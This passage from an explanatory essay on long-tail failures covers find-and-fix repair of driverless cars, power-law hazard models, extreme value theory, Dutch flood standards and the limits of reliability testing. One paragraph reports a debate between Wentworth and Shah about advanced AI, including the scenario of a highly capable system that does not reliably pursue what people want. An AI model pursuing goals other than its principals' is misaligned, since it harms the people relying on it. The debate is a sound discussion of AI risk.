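The engineers could find out which of these cars they have long before the billion miles are over. After 10 million miles, they would have seen about ten failures in either case, too few to distinguish the two cars. After 100 million miles, the car with 100 hazards should have shown about 63 kinds of failure, and new kinds should be appearing about a third as often as at the start. The car with 100,000 hazards should have shown about 100 kinds, with no visible slowdown. Engineers can therefore use a log of failures to detect that the loop is not working, but not to decide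 what to do instead.

### Hazards that follow a power law

Real hazards are unlikely to share a single rate. Suppose instead that there are infinitely many hazards, ranked from most to least common, and that hazard i has rate c·i^(-β). The exponent β must be above 1 for the total failure rate to be finite. With a lower β, rare hazards make up more of that total.

After an exposure T, the engineers have probably found most hazards that occur more often than once per T, which are those up to a rank of about m = (cT)^(1/β). The rates of the hazards beyond rank m add up to about c·m^(1-β)/(β-1). Substituting for m makes the residual rate proportional to T^(-(1-1/β)), and replacing the sum in R(T) with an integral gives the same exponent. The formula resembles Taleb's for the error of a heavy-tailed average, but here β describes how often failures happen, not how large they are.

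By similar reasoning, the number of hazards the engineers have found and repaired grows as T^(1/β). The table shows what it takes to reduce the failure rate to a tenth of its current value.

| β | Exposure must grow by a factor of | Repairs must grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose the most common hazard strikes once in 1,000 trips. With β at 2, a car initially fails about once in 600 trips. After a million trips and about 56 repairs, it fails once in 36,000. With β at 1.25, it initially fails about once in 220 trips. After a million trips and about 1,150 repairs, it still fails once in 1,100. The starting rates differ by less than a factor of three, but the rates after a million trips differ by a factor of more than 30.

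Engineers can estimate β from how quickly their list of hazards grows. If 100 times the exposure has produced ten times as many kinds of failure, β is about 2. But this estimate comes from hazards common enough to have occurred already, and rarer ones may follow a different curve.

### Repairs that fail or add faults

Suppose each repair works with probability p and otherwise leaves the hazard unchanged. Repairs then remove hazards at the rate p·λ instead of λ, so the residual rate after an exposure T is what perfect repairs would have achieved after p·T. If half of all repairs fail, the engineers need twice the exposure to reach the same residual rate. Bishop and Bloomfield find a similar effect for faults that are hard to diagnose. If each fault has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it, their bound becomes N·d/(eT). This increase is modest compared with the factors in the table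 above.

Hazards that no repair can remove are a worse problem, because the system's failure rate can never fall below their combined rate. Koopman warns that retraining a driverless car on an edge case may not fix the failure. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system handles everything from sensor data to driving, making it hard for engineers to work out which new data would change a bad behaviour.

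Repairs can also add faults. If each repair adds an average of b new faults and b is less than 1, a program that starts with N faults will have had an average of N/(1-b) in total. With b at 0.1, this is only about 11% more. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a new fault makes little difference in the long run, however large it is. If a repair adds a fault at time t, that fault contributes at most 1/(e(T-t)) to the expected failure rate at time T. Once T is much larger than t, this is close to 1/(eT), the limit for a fault that was there from the start.

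This argument works if bad repairs are occasional, but it fails if they never stop. Suppose a program has 100 faults, each of which takes 1,000 hours on average to cause a failure, and every repair replaces one fault with another of the same kind. The program will keep failing about once every ten hours, however long the engineers work on it.

### A changing world

So far the list of hazards has been constant, but new ones also appear. Suppose they arise at an average rate of ν per mile, and each causes one failure before engineers fix it. In the long run, these failures must happen as often as new hazards arise, so the failure rate settles near ν and goes no lower. If each new hazard strikes at the rate λ, together they contribute ν(1-e^(-λT)) to the failure rate after an exposure T, which approaches ν as T grows. Making each hazard rarer only delays this, although the long-run rate is lower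 if some hazards disappear before they strike. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA document, describes a curve of similar shape for a different reason, in which early failures die away exponentially and leave a constant rate. It also explains that the average rate since the start approaches this constant slowly, so engineers need to separate the early failures from the permanent ones to see what rate the system is approaching.

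Many changes on the road come with time, regardless of a fleet's mileage. Suppose 50 new hazards appear in a city each year, and each eventually causes one failure. A fleet there will settle at 50 failures a year, however far it drives. That is one failure per 20,000 miles for a fleet that drives a million miles a year, and one per 20 million miles for a fleet that drives a billion.

The larger fleet keeps this advantage only if its engineers work quickly. If a repair takes two weeks, the fleet drives about 38 million miles in the meantime, and a hazard that occurs once in a million miles will cause about 38 more failures. A company that expands into new cities will also meet new hazards faster than one that doesn't.

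Changes that recur do less damage. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program that has P modes of use, spends equal time in each, and has N/P faults in each. When the program enters a new mode, its failure rate can jump because it is effectively untested there. But once it has been through all the modes, it has spent T/P in each, so the bound for each mode is (N/P)/(eT/P), which equals the original bound, N/(eT). Similarly, a car that has driven only in summer may fail more often in its first winter than in its second.

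A software update can also bring back hazards that engineers had already fixed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) warns that every update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. However, an update that leaves most of a car's behaviour unchanged should preserve most of the earlier repairs.

### The fire insurer with a limit on losses

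In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth uses the example of a fire insurer to argue that iterative improvement, his term for find-and-fix refinement, cannot handle long tails. The argument relies on the expected loss being infinite. If losses have a limit, the insurer's gain from preventing 95% of fires depends on the shape of the tail.

Suppose every fire costs between $1 million and $10 billion, and the density of fires that cost x million dollars is proportional to 1/x². Each tenfold range of costs then contributes equally to the expected loss, so fires of $1 million to $10 million cost as much in total as fires of $1 billion to $10 billion. The average fire costs about $9.2 million (ln 10,000 in millions). The smallest 95% of fires, those below about $20 million, account for about $3 million (ln 20) of that average. Preventing all of them removes about a third of the expected loss.

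With a somewhat thinner tail, of density 2/x³, the smallest 95% of fires are those below about $4.5 million, and preventing them reduces the expected loss by about 78%. With Wentworth's own figures, if claims of N million dollars or more occur once every N^1.5 months, the reduction is about 64%, which is between these cases.

So the insurer's losses fall, possibly by a lot, but by a smaller percentage than the number of fires. If it cut its premiums by 95% because it had 95% fewer fires, it would go broke in all of these cases.

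A limit on losses is not enough to make the company profitable either. One of Wentworth's readers suggested that the worst possible claim might be $10 billion, and concluded that the company would then make a profit. But on the same reading of Wentworth's figures, this limit lowers average monthly losses only from $3 million to about $2.98 million, still more than the $2.5 million the company earns each month.

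Wentworth adds that preventing the smaller fires may make things worse, because they served as "warning bells" for the larger ones. Another reader asked how small fires could warn of disasters with unrelated causes. This is a good objection, because in Wentworth's example fires of different sizes tend to have different causes. Small failures are useful warnings only when they share a cause with large ones, and then fixing that cause should prevent some of the large failures too.

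In the discussion, Wentworth put less weight on enormous losses. He agreed that most events have a limited size, and wrote that long tails are a problem mainly because there are many unrelated rare events, each with significant but limited consequences. He made an exception for risks to human survival.

### Whether many possible failures make failure likely

The arithmetic supports the reader's objection that the large number of possible failures in Wentworth's example doesn't make failure likely. If each of the 1.2 billion sets of six subsystems in his imaginary car caused trouble on one trip in 400 billion, together they would cause trouble on about one trip in 330. If each did so on one trip in a quadrillion, the total would be about one trip in 840,000. Engineers who fixed these problems one at a time would make no visible progress in either case, but in the second case trouble might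 already be rare enough that they wouldn't need to.

Wentworth assumed that interactions of this sort cause 30% of the problems, a figure he made up for the example. If the car needs help on one trip in 100, fixing everything else would leave it needing help on about one in 330, which is still far too often for a car without a driver. Progress would stop because of the number of combinations, at a level set by the 30% figure.

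Wentworth replied to this reader that engineers have barely started on the long tail if their cars still fail because of simple classification mistakes. He added that human drivers have backup rules, such as "don't hit things", that work even when the driver misidentifies an object.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was the reader who suggested that a product becomes useful below some threshold failure rate. He gave several reasons to expect thresholds. Some failures are unacceptable, as with self-driving cars. A low failure rate can still mean many failures when a product has many users, and other companies can't build on a product that keeps failing. For example, he suggested that a product might win 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.01% and 99% at 0.001%. He thought that reaching the threshold usually takes more effort than people expect.

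In the power-law model, that effort can vary widely from field to field. Suppose again that the most common hazard occurs once in 1,000 trips. With β at 2, the engineers would need about 79,000 trips to reach a failure rate of 0.01% and about 7.9 million to reach 0.001%, both of which a company could manage. With β at 1.25, they would need about 67 billion trips for 0.01% and 100,000 times as many for 0.001%. Shah's threshold exists in both cases, but a company could reach it by testing and fixing only with β at 2.

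Wentworth guessed that people "basically never" build highly reliable, complex software by starting with a buggy program and fixing problems as they come up. He said they also use methods such as formal specifications, proofs of correctness and tests designed to break the system. Since he and Shah agreed that much software is useful without being very reliable, this part of the dispute is mostly about which products need a lower failure rate than fixing problems as they come up can achieve.

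Koopman similarly asks whether driverless car companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks they cannot catch every one, but says that safety never required this. He believes that catching enough is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that cars will rely on remote human assistants in the meantime.

The required failure rate also depends on what happens after a failure. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, argues that engineers can justify claiming more safety than testing alone would support if they consider other factors, including mitigation outside the software. If an outside safeguard stops nine in ten failures from causing an accident, the accident rate immediately falls tenfold. Under the power-law model, achieving the same reduction through testing and fixing would take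 100 times the exposure if β is 2 and 100,000 times if β is 1.25. But the safeguard has to work against hazards that nobody has found yet, as a rule like "don't hit things" might.

Wentworth wrote the essay because of an earlier disagreement with Shah about advanced AI. He had understood Shah to believe that fixing problems as they came up could remove most of the risk. Shah replied that AI systems would quite likely keep making dumb mistakes, some of which might kill people, but he was more hopeful about preventing a catastrophe that threatened humanity's survival. He thought an AI system could hardly cause such a catastrophe by accident, and would have to be very good at handling new situations to cause one. He argued that such a system should also handle rare cases well. Shah himself raised the counterargument that a system might become very capable in new situations without reliably pursuing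 what people want in them. Wentworth thought this was roughly the right objection.

### How many hazards one repair removes

All these models assume that each repair removes a single hazard, and Shah's point about unfamiliar situations bears on that assumption. Wentworth states it outright, writing that patching one problem won't fix the others. In Koopman's example, suppose the 100,000 hazards fall into 100 classes of 1,000 each, and one repair fixes a whole class. Each class comes up once in 100 million miles, as each hazard does in the example with 100 hazards, so engineers are very likely to find and fix them all in a billion miles of testing. The roads and the starting failure rate are unchanged, so the improvement comes from the broader repairs.

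Koopman recommends something like this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, saying it will help to generalize from observed road data to whole classes of unusual situations. He doesn't think this will be enough, and also wants cars to detect surprises and stay safe anyway. His team's discovery about yellow clothing shows the value of a broad repair. Adding many people in yellow clothing to the training data might fix thousands of scenes that the car has never encountered, while adding one missed pedestrian might fix one.

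Engineers can check how broad their repairs are by setting aside some of the failures in their log, repairing the system using only the others, and counting how many of the set-aside failures no longer occur. This tests the repairs only against classes of failure that are already in the log.

Whether the loop can work therefore depends mainly on how much of the failure rate comes from rare classes of hazard, not on the number of possible failures. A class is whatever one repair can fix, and it is rare if it occurs on average less than once in the exposure the engineers can accumulate. If the failure rate from rare classes is acceptably low and new classes arise slowly, finding and fixing failures can be enough. If rarer classes also do more harm, the engineers need to estimate how much of the expected harm comes from them, which is much harder to do from the log.

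## Estimating unseen extremes from observed ones

Engineers can sometimes use smaller events to estimate how often very large events of the same kind will happen. The main statistical method for this is extreme value theory, which took shape in the 1920s. One of its founders, Leonard Tippett, worked on making stronger thread for the British cotton industry and realized that a thread's strength depends on its weakest fibres.

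### From large events to larger ones

Averages of many independent observations tend to follow a bell curve, even if the observations themselves do not. A similar theorem covers maxima. Suppose n independent observations come from one distribution. If their maximum, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to the generalized extreme value family. The family has three parameters, which are location, scale and shape, and the shape parameter is written ξ (the Greek letter xi).

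Using only the highest event of each year wastes data, because the second-highest level in a stormy year may exceed the highest in a calm one. The peaks-over-threshold method uses every event above a high threshold. According to a related theorem, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that an event above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

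(1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale, in the same units as y, and ξ is the same shape parameter as for maxima. It determines what kind of tail the events have:

- If ξ is negative, the events have an upper limit, at a height of σ/|ξ| above the threshold.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(-y/σ), and the chance falls exponentially. The Gaussian distribution has a ξ of zero.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with Taleb's exponent α equal to 1/ξ. Wentworth's fire insurer, with an α of 1.5, has a ξ of about 0.67.

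Taleb objects that many different curves can fit the same data. These theorems reduce the choice of curve to the choice of a few numbers, but only above a high enough threshold, and they do not specify how high. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer events to fit it to.

### A worked example

A level's return period is the average time between events that exceed it. The sea has a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the 10,000-year level in any year, and about a 1% chance of doing so in a century. Nuclear regulators require estimates of this level, according to *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022).

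Suppose the sea at some harbour rises above 2 m once a year on average, and σ is 0.5 m. Setting the formula equal to 1/T gives a T-year level of 2 + σ(T^ξ - 1)/ξ metres, or 2 + σ·ln T if ξ is zero.

| Return period | ξ = -0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 years** | 3.0 m | 3.2 m | 3.5 m |
| **100 years** | 3.8 m | 4.3 m | 5.8 m |
| **1,000 years** | 4.5 m | 5.5 m | 9.5 m |
| **10,000 years** | 5.0 m | 6.6 m | 15.3 m |

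The 10-year levels differ by less than half a metre, but the 10,000-year levels differ by more than 10 m. If engineers assumed that ξ was zero and built a 6.6 m wall, but ξ was really 0.2, the sea would overtop the wall about once every 185 years.

A century of data contains about 100 events above the threshold. The typical error in an estimate of ξ from n events is about (1 + ξ)/√n. If the true value is zero, the error is about 0.1, so the engineers could easily get -0.1 or 0.1, which would put the 10,000-year level at 5.0 m or 9.6 m even if they knew σ exactly. They would need about 10,000 years of data to reduce the error to 0.01.

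The century's highest flood would not be enough to determine ξ either. It has a 90% chance of lying between 3.5 m and 4.7 m if ξ is -0.1, between 3.8 m and 5.8 m if ξ is zero, and between 4.5 m and 10.9 m if ξ is 0.2. A record of 4.6 m would fall within all three ranges. The 100 events together would usually be enough to distinguish a ξ of -0.1 from 0.2, but not from zero.

### The Dutch flood standard

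The Netherlands designed its sea defences using an extrapolation of this kind. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke dikes across the south-west of the country and killed 1,836 people there. Until the middle of the century, Dutch engineers had built dikes about half a metre higher than the highest recorded water level, according to *The 1953 Great Flood*, a book chapter on the disaster. Taleb criticizes much the same rule in his example of the town and its levees.

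Within three weeks, the government appointed a Delta Committee, which asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam to study how often very high water occurs. The mathematician David van Dantzig led the work. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) reproduces his data, the annual high tides from 1888 to 1937 at Hoek van Holland, near Rotterdam. Van Dantzig assumed that the frequency of high water falls exponentially with height, which corresponds to a ξ of zero, and extrapolated this relationship far beyond his 50 years of data.

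Van Dantzig and Hemelrijk (1958), in *Extrapolatie van de frequentielijn der hoge waterstanden te Hoek van Holland*, also extrapolated from selected storms. A re-analysis by Dillingh, de Haan and colleagues (1993), *De basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust*, lists the selection criteria. The storms had to fall between November and January, and the water had to reach at least 1.7 m above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level. This selection resembles the peaks-over-threshold method but also limits the data to winter storms.

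Statistics alone could not determine which return period to choose. Van Dantzig balanced the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent, and thought that about 6 m above NAP was a reasonable height for Hoek van Holland. With pessimistic values for every input, he got 6.73 m. The committee chose 5 m, which it took to be the 10,000-year level. This was 1.15 m above the water level there in 1953. The committee also agreed to leave uncertainty about the method out of its report. It feared that people would take "once every 125,000 years" to mean they were safe for the next 125,000 years.

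Dillingh and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the 10,000-year level at Hoek van Holland ran from 3.1 m to 6.9 m, as de Valk and van den Brink (2025) report in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data…*. The lower end is below the 3.85 m that the sea reached in 1953.

The Netherlands has revised the standard several times. In 1996 it gave legal force to standards ranging from one in 1,250 a year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to one in 10,000 for the most populated part of the coast. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making all of them at least ten times stricter, because there were more people and property to protect. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, found that the costs and benefits did not support such an increase for every standard. His analysis supported stricter standards mainly along the rivers, and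 many coastal standards already seemed relatively high.

A larger change came in 2017. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), the old standards specified a water level that a dike had to withstand, while the new ones specify the probability of a flood, which also depends on the dike's strength. In the 1953 flood, the first dikes gave way about three hours before the expected high tide, which shows why strength matters. The new standards aim to keep each person's risk of dying in a flood below one in 100,000 a year. On the coast, they allow a flood once in 5,000 to once in a million years, depending on the place.

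Most of the main defences do not yet meet the standards, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision for Flood Risk Management*, and they have until 2050 to do so. A recent evaluation found no reason to change the standards for most dikes, but it supported less strict standards for most dikes on the Wadden Islands, off the north coast. In response, Vellinga-Beemsterboer, Boelsma-Hoekstra and Bromet (2026) introduced a parliamentary motion asking the government to wait until the plans for protecting the islands were clearer.

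### Using simulated weather to lengthen the record

De Valk and van den Brink, of the Dutch meteorological institute KNMI, wanted to estimate ξ without waiting thousands of years. They used an archive of forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF, which has run 25 to 50 simulations of the next seven months at the start of every month since 1981. After the first few weeks, the storms in a simulation no longer match the real ones, but they could still have happened. The researchers discarded the first month of each simulation, which left more than 8,000 years of weather. They fed the simulated winds and air pressures into a model of the North Sea to calculate water levels on the Dutch coast.

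They took only the shape of the tail from the simulations and estimated its location and scale from tide gauges with up to about 140 years of measurements. If a weather model made every storm 10% too weak, the error would change the tail's scale but would not change its shape. Two models that differed in resolution and in how they represented drag at the sea surface produced nearly the same shape. The shape from the simulated water levels was also compatible with the measurements at five of the six gauges.

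On average, the method reduced the uncertainty in the estimated 10-million-year level by a factor of 2.4, compared with fitting the same kind of curve to measurements alone. The researchers used a generalized Weibull curve, a relative of the generalized Pareto that they think works better for very long return periods. Compared with the usual generalized Pareto fit to measurements, the uncertainty fell by a factor of 5.1. Both factors include an allowance, which the researchers call crude, for errors in the weather model. No one can check the curve's shape at such return periods against measurements, so errors that both models share could go unnoticed.

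The new estimates also changed the interpretation of the 1953 flood. At Hoek van Holland, a level that high should occur about once in 900 years, so it had about a 14% chance of appearing in the 132-year record. The researchers conclude that it was "no outlier". Earlier analysts had estimated higher frequencies for such floods because this single storm had shaped their curves.

### When the extrapolation breaks

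Extrapolation works best when the same mechanism produces both the recorded events and the larger ones, conditions stay stable, and there is enough data to estimate the shape. De Valk and van den Brink argue that North Sea winter storms meet the first condition, because they vary continuously in strength and do not seem to change character at any particular intensity.

Even perfect data about a common mechanism can lead to bad estimates if a rarer mechanism also produces extremes. Suppose that ordinary storms at the imaginary harbour have a ξ of zero and a σ of 0.5 m, but that a second kind of storm, with a σ of 2 m, also raises the sea above 2 m about once in 500 years. A century of records has an 82% chance of containing none of these rarer storms. Engineers who fitted the ordinary storms perfectly would then expect the sea to exceed 8.1 m once in about 200,000 years, but it would actually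 do so once in 10,000 years.

On the real coast, successive low-pressure systems may interact to produce considerably higher surges than single ones. KNMI found this in its simulations and warned that it affects extrapolation. The physics can also change above a certain level in a way that reduces the risk. For instance, waves in shallow water stop growing once they start to break.

Changing conditions, which statisticians call non-stationarity, are easiest to handle when they shift every event by the same amount. Analysts usually subtract the trend in average sea level from the record, fit the curve, and then add the expected future rise. The second Delta Committee gave 0.65 m to 1.3 m as plausible upper limits for the rise by 2100. If ξ is zero at the imaginary harbour, a rise of 0.65 m would turn the 10,000-year level into a 2,700-year level, and 1.3 m would turn it into a 740-year level.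 In a changing climate, a return period therefore describes the chance in a particular year, not a waiting time.

Changes in the storms themselves are harder to deal with. Statisticians can let σ or ξ vary over time, but they must then estimate more parameters from the same short record. De Valk and van den Brink warn that the shape may not stay constant if new kinds of extreme storm, such as the remains of tropical cyclones, reach the North Sea. Their 8,000 simulated years describe the climate of recent decades, so simulating more years of that climate would not solve this problem.

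### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette thinks that many crises are "dragon kings", events that are extremely large ("king") and have a different origin from other events in the same system ("dragon"). If one mechanism produces events of every size, as many models of power laws assume, an extremely large event may look like any other when it starts. A dragon king might give warning, because it develops through a process that people may be able to monitor, such as a feedback loop or the approach to a tipping point.

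Some of the evidence is statistical. Researchers fit a curve to most of the events and test whether the largest ones lie too far above it. They have reported such outliers in the radiation released by nuclear accidents, in stock market crashes and in the populations of countries' largest cities. Other evidence comes from physics. In some models of coupled oscillators, noise occasionally pushes the system into a region where small deviations grow, producing swings far larger than the rest. Systems close to a tipping point may also recover more slowly from small disturbances, and researchers have used similar warning signs to predict when pressure tanks for the Ariane rocket would rupture.

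Forest fires are directly relevant to find-and-fix refinement. If people put out every small fire, dead wood builds up until a fire starts that nobody can control. Preventing small fires makes the large ones worse in such a forest, whereas for Wentworth's insurer it leaves the large ones unchanged.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it may look, because whether an event is an outlier depends on the curve fitted to the data. The 1953 flood stands out on a plot of the Hoek van Holland record, yet de Valk and van den Brink's curve fits it without a special mechanism. Researchers who search many datasets will also find some outliers by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 datasets without a dragon king will appear to have one.

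A separate mechanism also doesn't guarantee a warning. The outliers in financial data include market falls after terrorist attacks such as the 2005 London bombings, which nobody could have predicted by monitoring share prices. Even a good warning sign can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a crash happens in one week in 1,000. If a signal appears before 90% of crashes but also in 5% of other weeks, only about 2% of signals would precede a crash. The idea is most convincing when people understand the mechanism independently of the outlier, as with dead wood in a forest.

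### How far this answers Taleb

Taleb doubted that extreme value theory could reduce the error in estimates of the tail. The Dutch research supports him when the estimates rely on measurements alone. De Valk and van den Brink conclude that even 140 years of measurements cannot reasonably constrain levels with return periods of 10,000 years or more. But the research also shows that knowledge from outside the record can reduce the error. Storm surges are roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed, and there is ample evidence that the square of the wind speed has a ξ close to zero. A Dutch engineer therefore has good reason to dismiss a ξ of 0.2, even though a century of tide measurements might not have ruled it out.

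Even a reliable estimate of water levels would not be enough to estimate harm reliably. *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018) points out that planners who know only a return level can't work out the damage from floods above it. Damage could have a much heavier tail than water levels do, which would put it in Taleb's dangerous fourth quadrant.

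To use this method on a machine, engineers need a measure of how close it came to failing. Traffic researchers, for example, have used extreme value theory to estimate collision rates from how narrow near misses were. Many software faults provide no such measure, because a program may handle every input correctly until it receives the one that crashes it.

No measure, however good, can be used to estimate the likelihood of a kind of event that is absent from the data. Several Dutch storm barriers have computer-controlled gates, and the Delta Programme's 2019 annual report warned that the barriers needed better protection against cyber attacks. A successful attack could leave a gate open during an ordinary storm, and water-level records contain no information about how likely that is.

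## Testing and repair: how low a failure rate can be shown

A kind of failure that doesn't appear in a system's record may be impossible, or it may be too rare to have happened yet. Engineers can't tell which from the record alone, but they can put an upper limit on how often such failures happen. The longer the system runs without one, the lower the limit, but no one can run a system long enough to show that it meets the strictest targets.

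### The rule of three

In the Poisson model, a system with failure rate r has a 5% chance of getting through an exposure T without failing when rT is about 3. Engineers who see no failures in that exposure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/T, a bound known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/T.

Here, 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were 3/T or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been at most 5%. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/T, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

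For civil aviation's target of 10^-9 failures per hour, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system would take about 342,000 years to run that long, and the fleet of 1,000 aircraft that Littlewood and Strigini imagined would take about 900 years of ordinary service. If the system failed once and nobody changed it, the requirement would rise to 4.7 billion hours. A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly 10^-9 per hour, it has a 5% chance of running three billion hours without a failure, and if its rate is a tenth of that, it has a 74% chance.

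In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure. The wait would be 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

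Even a program with no faults would have to run for three billion hours before its failure-free record justified claiming a failure rate as low as 10^-9 per hour.

### Whether repair shortens the test

Reliability growth models might shorten testing. If each repair has reduced the failure rate by a similar proportion, engineers might extend the trend to the latest version instead of testing it from scratch. Butler and Finelli checked how much time this would save, using data from Nagel and Skrivan. Nagel and Skrivan had removed bugs one at a time from six programs and recorded the failure probability per input after each removal.

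For program A1, the failure probability was 0.98 after the first bug was removed, 0.11 after the second, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli assumed the program would receive ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To meet their target, it could fail on no more than about 2.8 inputs in 10^15. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, which implies that each removal divides the failure probability by about 4. On this trend, A1 would need 23 removals. The last of those bugs would cause a failure once in about 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at normal operating speed.

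The results for all six programs are below. The second column comes from the slopes of Butler and Finelli's fitted lines.

| Program | Each removal divides the failure probability by | Removals needed | Years to find the last bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B2** | 37 | 9 | 45,000 |
| **A2** | 7.4 | 17 | 150,000 |
| **A1** | 4.1 | 23 | 340,000 |
| **B1** | 3.8 | 25 | 330,000 |
| **B3** | 3.7 | 25 | 530,000 |
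| **A3** | 1.7 | 58 | 680,000 |

All the times are very long because the last bug to be removed causes failures almost as rarely as the target rate allows. Removing it takes the program from failing slightly too often to failing rarely enough. Finding it therefore takes at least 1.14 million years divided by the factor in the second column. For B2, where repairs worked best, the shortcut reduces the time by a factor of only about 25.

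This estimate is also optimistic. It extends a line through six points across another 11 orders of magnitude, and A1's data already fall short of the line. A1's failure probability fell by a factor of nearly 400 over its first three versions, but by only about a third with each of the next three bug removals. At that slower pace, A1 would need about 65 more removals, and the last bug would take at least 760,000 years to find. The conclusion depends little on the small sample of six programs, because a different trend would change the number of repairs much more than the time needed to find the last bug.

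Littlewood and Strigini describe the same slowdown at much lower reliability. Engineers testing a command and control system saw 40 failures in the first 6,380 seconds of execution, and a growth model then estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. In the power-law model of hazards, this pace corresponds to a β of about 2.1, which is among the more favourable cases.

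### Trusting the last repair

Growth models are also unreliable for judging whether the latest repair made a program worse. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using them for safety-critical software, and it applies whatever the target failure rate. His conservative solution is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free operation since the last repair.

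For many systems, it is feasible to show a low failure probability by testing. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England.

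Suppose the software fails on demand 45,000 and an engineer repairs it. The repair has probably made the software safer, but under the rule, the engineers have to start counting demands again from zero. This is because the evidence for a strict numerical claim comes from the period in which nothing needed repair.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

The rule of three does not give the probability that a system will keep working. For that, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior distribution, describing how plausible each failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees no failures in an exposure T, they found that the chance of surviving a further exposure t is

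T/(T + t)

When t equals T, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has even odds of running for another 1,000, a 91% chance of running for another 100, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To show a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, the engineers would need to test for about ten billion hours without a failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

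Gradual deployment doesn't change these odds. If a system has run for a million hours without a failure, its chance of reaching 100 million hours without one is 1%, whether its owners expand the fleet all at once or in small steps. Small steps can reduce the harm, though, because the owners can stop when the first failure occurs.

Someone with more knowledge can start from a stronger prior. In one simple version, if the prior gives a system even odds of running for b hours without failure, then after a failure-free test of T hours it has even odds of running for a further b + T hours. If b is one million and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the figure rises only to 1,001,000, so nearly all the confidence was there before the test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims very high reliability after a feasible test must already have had good reasons to believe in it.

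A company's past success with a development method is usually only modest evidence that its next product will meet its reliability target. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves a one-in-12 chance that the new product misses its target. Even this calculation assumes that the ten earlier products are known to have succeeded, which is optimistic when success means an ultra-high reliability that nobody could test.

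### Slow systems and fast computers

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input an hour handles far fewer inputs in ten billion hours than a flight controller does. If each test took a tenth of a second, simulating those hours would take 31.7 years. The simulation would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one a month.

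They did not think this would help much in practice. Flight controllers receive at least ten inputs a second, and slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Even if a system received one input a minute and engineers could test it 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years, depending on which of the six programs' trends the system followed.

Computers have since become much faster. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes tests of a control algorithm already in service that ran 320 cases per second on each core, including the time to check the answers. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish Butler and Finelli's 31.7-year test in about 11 days.

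Ashmore also notes that engineers can sometimes avoid statistics by testing every possible input. In his example, a program takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which gives about 134 million combinations. The 32-core machine could test them all in under four hours. Find-and-fix refinement can then cover rare cases completely, because the engineers don't have to wait for a rare input to arrive. But one more 8-bit integer would extend the test to 39 days, and two more to 27 years. For some larger programs, engineers could still test every input that should trigger an emergency shutdown, if there are only a few million such inputs.

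Control software that runs continuously is harder to test. Its output depends on its internal state as well as on the latest input, so engineers need to test it with realistic sequences of inputs. Ashmore estimates that it would take 4.61 million hours of testing to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours, and thinks that much testing is barely plausible.

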